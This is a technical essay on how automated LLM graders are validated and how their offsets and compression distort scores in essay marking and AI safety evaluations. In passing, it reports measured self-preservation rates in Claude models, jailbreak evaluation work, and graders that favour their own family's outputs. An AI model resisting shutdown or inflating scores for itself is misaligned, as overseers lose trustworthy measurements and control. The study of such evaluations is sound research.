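Researchers often call an automated grader validated if it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. Unlike a fixed threshold, this standard adjusts to the difficulty of the task and doesn't require a level of agreement that no person could reach. But a grader can also meet it by having a systematic bias of the same size as people's random errors in place of those errors.

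Let c be the grader's offset and s the standard deviation of its random error. The average squared difference between two people is 2σ², and between the grader and one person it is σ² + c² + s². The grader therefore agrees with people as well as they agree with each other if

c² + s² = σ².

A grader with no random error can meet this standard with an offset as large as σ, so if σ is 0.7 points, it can score every answer 0.7 points too high. Averaging over many answers shrinks people's random errors but not this offset. People also have lasting habits of leniency or strictness, though these partly cancel if several people share the work. Leaving one person out, as He and colleagues do, makes the comparison fairer but doesn't solve this problem, because c² and σ² still count equally.

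A grader that compresses its scores into a narrow range can also pass the check. Elangovan and colleagues had Mistral Large score the coherence of machine-written summaries from 1 to 5. Its alpha with the median of three experts was 0.49, not far below the 0.55 among the experts themselves. But it never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, while the experts' median was 5 for over 24% of the summaries. The ETS guidelines for essay-scoring software add a separate limit on the mean difference, which guards at least against offset.

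*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses a statistical test to compare a grader with people. At least three people score a sample of items, usually 50 to 100. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the grader's score or that person's is closer to the remaining people's scores on each item. A tie counts as a win for both. The grader beats the person if its share of wins is significantly higher than the person's share minus a tolerance. The tolerance allows for the cost of human labour, and the recommended value is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. The grader passes if it beats at least half the people.

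The test uses distances between scores, so an offset in the automated grader's scores counts against it. The size of that penalty depends on how much the human graders disagree. Results from 1,600 summaries scored by both Gemini 1.5 Pro and three experts show this effect. The averages below are calculated from the published score distributions.

| | Coherence | Consistency with the source |
|---|---|---|
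| Experts' average | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Gemini's average | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Signed error | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Pearson's r with the experts | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Experts beaten | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Result | pass | fail |

Gemini passed the check on coherence but not on consistency, although it was equally strict on both and its correlation was lower on coherence. The experts gave 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency, so they usually agreed with each other, and Gemini's frequent 4s made it do worse than they did. Their coherence scores varied more, so Gemini's strictness counted against it less. GPT-4o even beat all three experts on coherence, although it gave a 5 to fewer than 1% of the summaries, compared with 25% for the experts.

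A grader can also pass the test while hardly distinguishing between items. Mistral 7B gave 97% of the summaries a 5 for consistency and beat all three experts, although its correlation was only 0.10. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a grader that always answered 5 would pass, and suggest giving more weight to items with rare scores. They also describe a rank-based version of the test, which can't detect an offset.

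Suppose three experts' errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the automated grader has no random error. With a tolerance of 0.2 and a large sample, the grader passes with an offset of up to about 1.1σ. The test is therefore easiest to pass when the experts are unreliable. Calderon and colleagues advise researchers to report how well the experts agree and to lower the tolerance if they agree poorly.

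A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), doesn't need the same people to score every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the grader's, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls by more than a set margin. By default, the margin is 10% of the human disagreement (1 minus the human alpha). With the interval version of alpha and a human alpha of 0.5, this again allows an offset of about 1.1σ. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 data sets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt. In simulations, even a random grader sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1, so they recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

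Neither test shows the direction of a bias, and neither can detect an error that the automated grader shares with the human graders. An automated grader can also pass while failing to match some of the human graders. On DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, four models passed the newer test against the whole pool of raters. When Omar and colleagues tested each demographic group separately, three of the four failed against the Latinx raters.

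## When does a hidden bias change the decision?

Whether a grader's bias matters depends on how people use its scores. Suppose that a grader's average score for system i is

ḡᵢ = aᵢ + b·h̄ᵢ,

where h̄ᵢ is the average human score, aᵢ is a constant that may differ between systems, and b is below 1 if the grader compresses differences. The gap it reports between two systems is then

ḡ₁ − ḡ₂ = (a₁ − a₂) + b·(h̄₁ − h̄₂).

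If the constant is the same for both systems, it cancels, and the better system still scores higher. Compression shrinks the gap between them. With b = 0.6, a true improvement of 0.5 points appears as 0.3, which could lead a developer to reject a worthwhile update. If the grader also gives the worse system an extra 0.4 points, the worse system scores higher.

| Use of the scores | Same offset for all systems | Offset that differs between systems | Compression |
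|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the system with the higher average | No effect | Can reverse the choice | Same choice, smaller gap |
| Publishing an average score | Wrong by the offset | Wrong by a different amount for each system | Too close to the middle |
| Publishing the share above a cutoff | Wrong, and the order of systems can change | Wrong, and the order can change | Wrong, and the order can change |

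Comparing systems scored by different graders, or by different versions of one grader, also belongs in the third column, because the difference between the graders' offsets then looks like a difference between the systems.

### A one-point error at a cutoff

Suppose that 100 transcripts deserve the following scores for how strongly an AI system misbehaved, and that 7 or more counts as a violation.

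| Deserved score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 20 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The true violation rate is 30%. A grader that scores one point too low gives a 6 to the 12 transcripts that should get exactly 7, so it reports a rate of 18%.

| Grader | Reported rate | Signed error | Spearman's ρ | Weighted kappa |
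|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point too low | 18% | −0.80 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| One point too high | 37% | +0.96 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Shrinks differences by a quarter | 18% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Shrinks differences by half | 4% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

All four graders would pass the usual agreement thresholds, and two have no signed error, yet their reported rates range from 4% to 37%. The first two signed errors are slightly smaller than a point because the scale stops at 1 and 10. The last two graders give decimals and shrink scores toward the average of 4.41.

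The error in the rate depends on how many transcripts lie near the cutoff, which can differ between systems. Suppose a second system has 24 violations, only three of which deserve a score of exactly 7. The strict grader reports 21% for it and 18% for the first system, so the second system looks worse even though it is safer. The grader scores both systems the same way, so comparing their average scores would have removed nearly all of its offset.

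### Twelve essay graders

For *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026), Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses in advance, then had 12 language models score 2,377 student essays three times each. Of these, 977 were practice essays in Portuguese for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which uses a scale from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were in English, from the ASAP collection, and two trained raters had scored each one.

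On the Portuguese essays, all 12 graders had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores, but their offsets ranged from +30 to −189 points. The table shows six of the graders. Its last column, calculated from the published figures, is the error that would remain after subtracting each grader's offset.

| | Signed error | Pearson's r | Weighted kappa | RMSE | RMSE without the offset |
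|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 183 | 181 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 165 | 163 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 165 | 160 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 216 | 158 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 243 | 153 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation, but their average scores differ by 149 points. Sonnet 4.6 has the largest error of the 12 graders before each grader's offset is removed and the smallest afterwards. Llama 3.3, which is tied for the highest weighted kappa, has the largest error after the offsets are removed. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so after this adjustment Llama 3.3 is no more accurate than a grader that gives every essay the average score.

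The human reference for these essays is weak because each essay has only one score, from a website that corrects practice essays, with no information about who gave it. It is therefore unclear how far each automated grader's scores are too high or too low, but the 219-point spread between graders doesn't depend on the human scores. On the English essays, the two trained raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the automated graders' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it.

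The graders' offsets differed between the two sets of essays. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient grader on the Portuguese essays, but on the English ones it was too strict by an average of 19% of the range. Sonnet 4.6 went from strictest to the middle of the group. Rewording the rubric hardly changed the graders' ranking by leniency on the Portuguese essays (Kendall's τ = 0.89), but changed it considerably on the English ones (τ = 0.56).

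Sunkavalli also looked for compression. On the Portuguese essays, the graders scored the weakest fifth 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low, but regression to the mean exaggerates such figures. Sunkavalli therefore grouped the English essays by one rater's scores and compared the graders with the other rater. In two of the four sets, all 11 graders became stricter as the essays got better. A third set showed no compression, and in the fourth, which consists of long stories, the graders exaggerated the differences between essays. So a developer can't assume that a grader that compresses scores on one kind of work will do so on another.

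### What 100 anchor essays repaired

At a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Portuguese essays had a passing human score but a failing score from Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then estimated Nova Lite's offset from 100 anchor essays with known human scores and used it to correct the scores of the rest.

| Nova Lite at a pass mark of 600 | Uncorrected | Offset removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly failed | 56% | 10% |
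| Wrongly passed | 1% | 16% |
| All wrong decisions | 57% | 26% |

The correction more than halves the number of wrong decisions, but 26% of essays still get the wrong result, and many of the remaining errors now pass essays that should fail. Some of these may be errors in the human scores. On one English set, where a second trained rater was the reference, the first rater wrongly failed 4% of essays. The uncorrected automated graders wrongly failed between 11% and 86%, with a median of 66%.

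The first ten anchor essays gave most of the benefit, reducing the average RMSE across graders from 191 points to 167. It fell to 162 with 30 anchors and 160 with 100. Fitting a straight line instead of subtracting a constant brought it to 154, but the difference was within the margin of error.

A third method, equipercentile equating, gives the grader's scores the same distribution as the human scores, and its RMSE was 178. Restoring the full spread of scores explains this error more simply than overfitting, which is Sunkavalli's explanation. When both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 180 and their correlation is 0.515 (the graders' average), the RMSE is 180 × √(2 × 0.485) = 177, regardless of the number of anchors.

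### New versions and mixed graders

The audit included five pairs of older and newer models from the same company. Every change of version moved the average score on the Portuguese essays by more than chance would explain.

| Change of version | Shift in average score | Weighted kappa before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32, 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36, 0.25 |
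| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36, 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18, 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | 0.38, 0.38 |

If a school switched graders from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its students' scores would appear to fall by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations, even if they wrote equally well. Calibrating each version on 100 anchor essays removes this decline on average, leaving an error of up to 13 points in 95% of cases.

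Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", meaning that new versions would change the average score without changing weighted kappa. The data refuted this, since kappa clearly moved in four of the five pairs. The exception was the change from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, where the grader switched from lenient to strict, with its offset going from +30 to −40, but kappa barely changed. This is probably because weighted kappa depends on the square of the offset, so the offset's sign has no effect.

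Comparing average scores is also a more sensitive check than watching kappa. If both versions score the same 20 anchor essays, comparing their averages detects each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift requires about 100 essays. Watching kappa on 20 essays would detect the 133-point shift 77% of the time, and would not show whether the new version was stricter.

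Sunkavalli also tested the prediction that correcting for severity would change which graders rank highest on weighted kappa, and it failed. Sixteen pairs of graders swapped places, but the largest change was 0.029, and chance alone could produce a change of up to 0.107. The test was too weak to settle much, because all 12 kappas lie between 0.18 and 0.38. It also ranked only the graders, not the students or systems they grade.

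Mixing graders creates the same problem as changing versions. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), five graders scored AI customer-service agents on five criteria, and those scores determined whether an agent passed. One grader, Gemma-4-31B, gave higher average scores than the other four on every criterion, so an agent's chance of passing would depend partly on which grader it got. One correction per grader may not be enough. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues found that graders often disagreed about the same output, and that their consistency varied with the safety criterion and the language. The graders were more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on financial advice.

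### How safety evaluations check their graders

Safety evaluations often report the share of scores above a cutoff, and a common offset does the most damage to this kind of result. For Bloom, Gupta and colleagues compared graders by rank correlation, but they use the winner, Claude Opus 4.1, with a cutoff of 7. Anthropic's announcement of the tool gives correlations for some other candidates: 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 0.86 for Opus. These are good reasons to prefer Opus, but even a grader with a correlation of 1 could report 18% instead of 30% if all its scores were too low by the same amount.

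The comparison by bands partly fills this gap. Gupta and colleagues write that they care most about the extremes because they often use thresholds, and the lower edge of their high band, which runs from 7 to 10, is the cutoff. But they looked for systematic error only among transcripts that one side rated low and the other high. A grader that gave a 6 to every transcript a human scored 7 would produce no such cases. They report no signed error, and 40 transcripts are too few to measure one precisely. If the grader and human put 15% of transcripts on opposite sides of the cutoff, the standard error of the difference between the shares they score at or above it is √(0.15/40), or about 6 percentage points, so a bias of 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

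Gupta and colleagues also ran Bloom on models instructed to show ten odd behaviours, such as flattery, and on the same models without the instructions. The rates differed clearly for nine of the ten behaviours. This is good evidence that the grader can tell the behaviours apart, but the test could miss an offset because it would affect both versions of a model. An offset probably wouldn't overturn Bloom's largest findings, such as the self-preservation rates of 85% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 10% for Opus 4.5. Gaps of a few points are much less certain. Bloom can also report average scores, which would be better for comparing models if the grader has the same offset for every model.

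Some evaluations check agreement at the cutoff. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of unsafe reasoning, reports kappas of 0.71 and 0.74 between graders and humans at its threshold for "unsafe". Kappa at the cutoff is more relevant here than a correlation, but it doesn't show whether the graders label too many or too few cases unsafe.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) tests AI counsellors and counts a severity of 2 or more as harmful. On 100 dialogues, its grader agreed with experts 78% to 87% of the time and caught 92% to 95% of the harmful ones, but its kappas were only 0.33 to 0.39. These figures imply that the experts judged roughly 80% of the dialogues harmful, and that the grader also flagged about 60% of the harmless ones. If a counsellor rarely did harm, such a grader would still flag most of its dialogues as harmful.

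*Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that see through a user's camera, sets its grader's cutoff by comparing the grader's yes/no decisions with the majority view of three people on 225 answers. Adjusting the cutoff this way can compensate for a grader that scores consistently too high or too low, but agreement measured on those same answers will be somewhat inflated.

*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) shows how inaccurate an unadjusted cutoff can be. The study tests whether models that notice contradictory evidence still give dangerous advice. Three versions of Qwen2.5 rated answers from 0 to 3, and a score of 2 or more counted as dangerous. People labelled 194 of the same answers.

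| | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share rated dangerous | 41% | 55% | 32% | 15% |
| Safe answers rated dangerous | 38% | 50% | 24% | |
| Kappa with humans | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.38 | |

The graders tended to treat answers that discussed a risk as endorsing it. They also understated differences between models. By the formula for reported rates, a true difference of 10 points would shrink to about 2 points under the 3B grader and 5 under the 14B one. The two smaller graders' rankings of the models correlated only weakly with the humans' ranking (ρ = 0.26).

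The graders' bias also created a false result. When the researchers instructed Mistral 7B to reconcile conflicting evidence before answering, the share of answers that the 3B grader labeled dangerous more than tripled. By human labels, that share went from 6% to 5%. The instruction probably made the model discuss risks more, which the grader misclassified as danger. A grader's bias can therefore differ between two conditions of one experiment, even when the model is the same. The researchers treat their automated danger rates as qualitative, and they checked their main claims against human labels.

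### Safety evaluations that report signed error

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) already reported signed error for nine graders of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Five people rated how fully each of 1,361 responses gave the attacker what they asked for, and the median rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was the reference. In the table, a positive error means the grader overstates the harm, and ρ compares rankings of the 17 jailbreak methods.

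| Grader | Signed error | MAE, all responses | MAE, responses humans scored above 0 | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | 0.37 | −0.39 |
| PAIR | +0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.76 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, with a rubric | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

PAIR and the moderation tool look equally good by overall MAE, but the signs of their errors show that PAIR exaggerates harm and the moderation tool misses it. The fourth column shows how badly the moderation tool does on the responses that matter.

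The negative correlations arise because the graders' bias varies between jailbreaks. Several older graders counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks which get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so its answers are often useless. The older graders overstate the success of these jailbreaks the most, so they get both the success rates and the ranking wrong.

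Later work confirms that the StrongREJECT grader is good and that MAE has limits. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) ranks the grader second among newer ones on two sets of human labels, with one of the lowest false positive rates. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reuses Souly and colleagues' human labels, 21% of which are positive, and adds F1 because a grader that rarely flags anything can still get a low MAE. With one language model, the paper's new method had an MAE of 0.15 and an ordinary grader had 0.19. The difference in F1 was much clearer. Depending on the language model, the new method scored 0.61 to 0.69 and the ordinary grader 0.07 to 0.58. The StrongREJECT grader had an MAE of about 0.38 with two of these models, five times the original figure with GPT-4o mini. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but a rubric validated with one model needs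 to be checked again with another.

*FUSE* (2026), which tests whether AI models assist with chemical and biological misuse, describes its grader more fully than most safety evaluations from that year. The grader, GPT-4o mini, scores from 0 to 100 how well a model resists pressure over a conversation ("defence") and how harmful its answers are when it complies ("harm"). Three experts scored 50 defence items and 50 harm items.

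| | Defence | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ, grader and experts | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC, grader and experts | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC among experts | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Signed error | +23.8 | +18.4 |

The grader gives high numbers on both measures, so it makes models look too safe on defence, where a high score is good, and too dangerous on harm, where a high score is bad. Calling it "lenient" would be misleading.

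The offset for defence rises from +17 points on conversations that the grader rates safe to +31 on borderline ones and +40 on unsafe ones. Subtracting 23.8 from every score would still leave unsafe conversations looking about 16 points too safe. *FUSE* therefore draws conclusions only from the order of its scores. This is sensible, provided the offset doesn't also depend on which model is being graded.

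### Graders that favour some models

Self-preference, a grader's tendency to overrate its own outputs, is hard to measure. A grader might give its own answers high scores because they are good, or because it gives everyone high scores. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate these explanations with a regression:

grader's score = constant + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if the answer is from a related model) + error.

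The constant, which differs between graders, captures general leniency, and β captures compression. The terms γ and λ capture only the extra points a grader gives some answers over others of equal quality. For example, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, an answer that humans score 0.5 gets 0.40 if it comes from another company's model and 0.65 if it is the grader's own.

Nine models each answered 596 prompts and graded all the answers on six criteria, and three people rated each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. GPT and Claude graders also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral graders did not. Llama 3 8B graded its own answers more harshly than those of other models. The effects were small, but the differences between models were small too. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about 0.02 apart on a 0-to-1 scale, roughly the size of the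 bias.

Noise in the human scores could inflate these estimates. The raters' average Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.28, though skewed scores explain part of that. This noise makes β too small, so if a grader's own answers really are better than most, γ includes some of that advantage. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found similar results when they used the scores of graders from other families as the reference, which makes this explanation less likely.

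A bias of this kind can be large enough to matter without being statistically significant. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 scored work that people had produced with help from GPT or Claude models. On a five-point scale, it scored the GPT group 0.33 points higher than human raters did, and the Claude group 0.15 points higher. The 0.18-point difference between these gaps was not significant (p = 0.07), but the GPT group led by 0.29 points in GPT-5's scores and by only 0.12 in the human ratings. The bias does little harm in this study, which mainly compares stronger and weaker models within each family, but it would matter when comparing the two families.

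Offsets can also differ for reasons other than family. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a grader labelled machine-written text as hateful or not, and its error rate depended on which model had written the text. Most of its errors on text from OPT, an older model, were harmless texts that it labelled hateful. The overall agreement of 87.6% on newly generated text does not show this.

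Bloom's grader is Claude Opus 4.1, and Claude models had the lowest rates of misbehaviour overall. Self-preference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the grader found one of the highest rates of self-preservation in its own transcripts. Comparing the grader's errors on Claude and other models would show whether it favours Claude, but Gupta and colleagues don't report those errors separately.

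*FUSE* does provide such a comparison, with five other graders as the reference. For harm, GPT-4o mini scored GPT models 7.9 points higher than those graders did, and other families only 1.4 to 2.6 points higher. The 12 models' harm scores span 8.6 points, so an extra 5 to 6 points for one family can change their order. GPT-5.4 has the fifth-highest harm score but would rank eighth or ninth if the other graders are right, so even using only the rankings doesn't remove the bias for this measure.

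## How can offset and compression be found and corrected?

A developer who can calculate a correlation or kappa can also look for bias, because both require anchor items that a person and the grader have scored. Five checks on these items show what kind of error the grader makes, and the developer can then use the same items to correct it.

### Five checks

The cheapest check is the signed error with a confidence interval. If the differences between grader and human have a mean of d̄ and a standard deviation of s over n items, the 95% interval is

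d̄ ± 1.96·s/√n.

With a mean difference of +0.30, a standard deviation of 0.9 and 100 items, the 95% confidence interval for the offset runs from +0.12 to +0.48. An interval that includes zero shows that the offset is negligible only if it is also narrow enough to exclude any offset that would matter. If a grader has the same spread as the humans and a correlation of 0.80 with them, ruling out an offset above the testing industry's limit of 0.15 standard deviations takes about 70 anchors, even when the measured offset is exactly zero.

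*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) lists signed error next to MAE for many combinations of model and prompt. On 1,038 exam answers, GLM-4 32B had almost the same MAE with two of the prompts (5.57 and 5.60 points), but its signed errors were +2.97 and −3.40. A strict prompt produced a signed error of −17.6 and a lenient one +15.2. Rewording the prompt can therefore remove an offset or create a much larger one, so the developer has to measure the offset again after every prompt change.

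The next check is the grader's standard deviation divided by the humans'. A ratio well below 1 suggests compression, but noise in the grader's scores raises the ratio and noise in the human scores lowers it. Two independent human scores per anchor avoid this problem, because the covariance between the grader and the first person can then be divided by the covariance between the two people. Random errors affect neither covariance on average, so the result is the factor by which the grader stretches or shrinks real differences. In the earlier example of 48 answers and two error-prone people, this factor is 1 for the perfect grader and 0.5 for the one that halves every difference. The ratios of standard deviations would be 0.76 and 0.38, which makes even the perfect grader look compressed.

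The grader's average score at each human score shows where on the scale the errors occur. Calculating these averages takes more anchors, because each level needs enough of its own. With ten answers at a level and the same standard deviation of 0.9, the average error there is uncertain by about 0.56 points either way. Regression to the mean can be mistaken for compression, so the answers should be grouped by one person's scores and the grader's scores in each group compared with a second person's.

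A confusion matrix has a row for each human score and a column for each grader score, and each cell contains the number of items with that pair of scores. It can distinguish graders with the same average. Graders B and C both average 2 on the two answers that humans scored 2, but B gives each a 2, while C gives them a 1 and a 3.

For yes/no labels, the four counts in the matrix give both error rates. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, shows why both rates matter. Fourteen language models checked feedback that the same 14 models had written on 366 faulty Python programs. They accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If 90% of the feedback is valid, a grader with error rates of 4% and 75% still agrees with people on 89% of items.

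In 1986, Bland and Altman proposed an alternative to correlation, a plot that shows every item as a point. The vertical axis is the difference between the grader's and the human's scores, and the horizontal axis is the average of the two scores. Horizontal lines mark the mean difference and the "limits of agreement", which lie 1.96 standard deviations above and below it. If the differences are roughly normal, about 95% of them fall between the limits.

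For Grader A, every point lies on a level line at +1, and both limits are +1. For B, the points fall from +1 at the low end to −1 at the high end. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.76, so B's limits are −1.5 and +1.5. These limits make B look erratic, although its errors can be predicted exactly from the human score. When the points slope like this, Bland and Altman's limits need to follow the slope.

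| Check | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed error | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio of standard deviations | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Average score where humans gave 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 3, 3 |
| Scores where humans gave 2 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Limits of agreement | +1 to +1 | −1.5 to +1.5 | −2.1 to +2.1 |
| Pattern in the plot | Level line at +1 | Falls from +1 to −1 | Scatter above and below zero |

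The plot slopes whenever the two standard deviations differ, because the covariance between the difference and the average is half the difference between the two variances. It therefore has the same weakness as the ratio of standard deviations. Even a perfect grader would produce a downward slope when compared with one noisy person.

### Models that estimate severity

These checks compare one grader with one set of reference scores. When many raters score many items on several criteria, a statistical model can estimate each rater's severity separately from the quality of the items. The standard one in educational testing is the many-facet Rasch model, which Michael Linacre introduced in 1989. In the form given by *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026),

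log(P_k / P_k−1) = θ − δ − λ − τ_k,

where P_k is the probability that a rater gives an item the score k on some criterion. θ is the quality of the item, δ the difficulty of the criterion, λ the severity of the rater, and τ_k the difficulty of getting a k instead of the score just below it. Suppose a rater with a severity of 0 is equally likely to give an answer a 3 or a 4. For a rater with a severity of 1, the odds of a 4 fall to e⁻¹, or 0.37 to 1. That rater gives a 4 in only 27% of the cases where it gives either a 3 or a 4.

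Severity has no natural zero, so the model can only measure how strict a rater is relative to other raters or a fixed reference. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one model to human ratings of summaries and another to ratings by language models. Separate fits show which raters are strict within each group, but not whether the language models as a group are stricter than people.

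Sachdeva and Boudol solved this problem in their study of hate speech by fixing the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at values estimated from human ratings. They then estimated only the language models' severities and the thresholds between answer options. All nine models were less severe than the median human, which here means that they called comments hateful more readily. Among 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (r = 0.52), and so closer to people.

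Subtracting a single offset per model corrects only its overall severity, and Sachdeva and Boudol found errors that this would leave in place. They added a term for each combination of model and question, and 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. The models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, but were mostly more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. All nine models flagged comments targeting Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments targeting gay people less readily. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by almost half.

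The Rasch model is also better suited to offset than to compression, because severity shifts all of a rater's scores in one direction. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that the standard version assumes all raters are equally consistent, which may be unrealistic. Generalised versions relax this assumption, and extended ones add terms for how a rater uses the scale, but both have more parameters and so need more data.

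In *Skewed Score* (2025), Dubois, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute use a similar regression, designed for evaluations that compare AI systems. Its simplest useful form is

latent score = β₀ + β₁·(grader) + β₂·(system),

where "grader" is +1 for the automated grader and −1 for the human, and "system" is +1 for system A and −1 for system B. Cutpoints that the model also estimates divide the latent score into the points of the actual scale. The grader's offset is 2β₁ and the gap between the systems is 2β₂, so one analysis answers both which system is better and how biased the grader is. Further terms can test whether a grader favours particular systems, items or long answers. Because the method is Bayesian, each estimate comes with a range of plausible values. Dubois and colleagues suggest checking whether this range lies within limits too small to matter, such as ±0.18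 on the latent scale. A shift of 0.18 would change a 50% chance of a higher score by less than five percentage points.

In their most instructive example, several people and automated graders scored the same answers, and Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which suggests severe disagreement. The regression showed that the people gave higher scores throughout, and that the differences between graders hardly varied from question to question. When Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's estimated offset and recalculated alpha, it rose substantially. The graders had mostly disagreed about the level of the scores rather than about which answers were better.

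The data in *Skewed Score* are all simulated, so its examples show that the regression can recover biases built into the data, but not how well it describes real graders. The grader term would also miss Grader B's compression, because B's errors average to zero. That compression would appear only in terms for each combination of grader and item, as leniency on weak answers and strictness on strong ones.

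Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply a related model to seven graders. They first check whether small changes to the prompt, such as typos and synonyms, alter how a grader uses its scale. No grader passed this check on every criterion. They then estimate each item's quality once from the grader's scores and once from human scores, and compare the two sets of estimates using a breadth ratio and a distance. The breadth ratio is the gap in estimated quality between items with the grader's highest and lowest scores, divided by the same gap for humans. The distance is measured between the two distributions of estimates. They interpret a ratio near 1 with a large distance as a sign that the grader is consistently too lenient or too strict.

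That reading seems wrong. The model places quality on a scale with a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1 each time, so an offset disappears before the comparison. Grader A sorts the answers into exactly the same groups as the humans but gives the groups different numbers, so its quality estimates would match the humans' and it would look perfect on both measures.

The paper's plots of estimated quality against human scores are more useful. For the coherence of summaries, the estimates rose with the human score for every grader, though at different rates. For one measure of image quality, they levelled off or fell. Rescaling can help with the coherence scores but not the image scores, because a rising line can't correct scores that don't rise with quality.

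### Correcting scores

The simplest correction subtracts the signed error from every score. A linear correction also changes the spread, and it comes in two versions. With ḡ and h̄ as the grader's and humans' means, and SD₁ and SD₂ as their standard deviations, the corrected score is

- fitted line: h̄ + r·(SD₂/SD₁)·(g − ḡ),
- matched spread: h̄ + (SD₂/SD₁)·(g − ḡ).

The fitted line gives the lowest squared error. Matching the spread gives the corrected scores the same mean and standard deviation as the human scores.

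| Mean squared error | Uncorrected | Offset subtracted | Fitted line | Matched spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grader B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Grader C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.21 |

Subtracting the offset corrects A completely but leaves B unchanged, because B's offset is zero. The fitted line turns B's 2s into 1.5s and its 3s into 3.5s, which halves the squared error. Matching the spread makes C worse because it stretches random errors along with real differences.

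A fitted line is better for estimating the score of a single answer, while matching the spread of the human scores is better for estimating the share of answers above a cutoff. Suppose human scores are normally distributed with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the grader's correlation with them is 0.6. Of the human scores, 6.7% are above 4.5. The fitted line leaves the grader's scores compressed, so only 0.6% of them are above 4.5. Matching the spread raises that share to 6.7%, though humans will have scored many of those answers at 4.5 or below.

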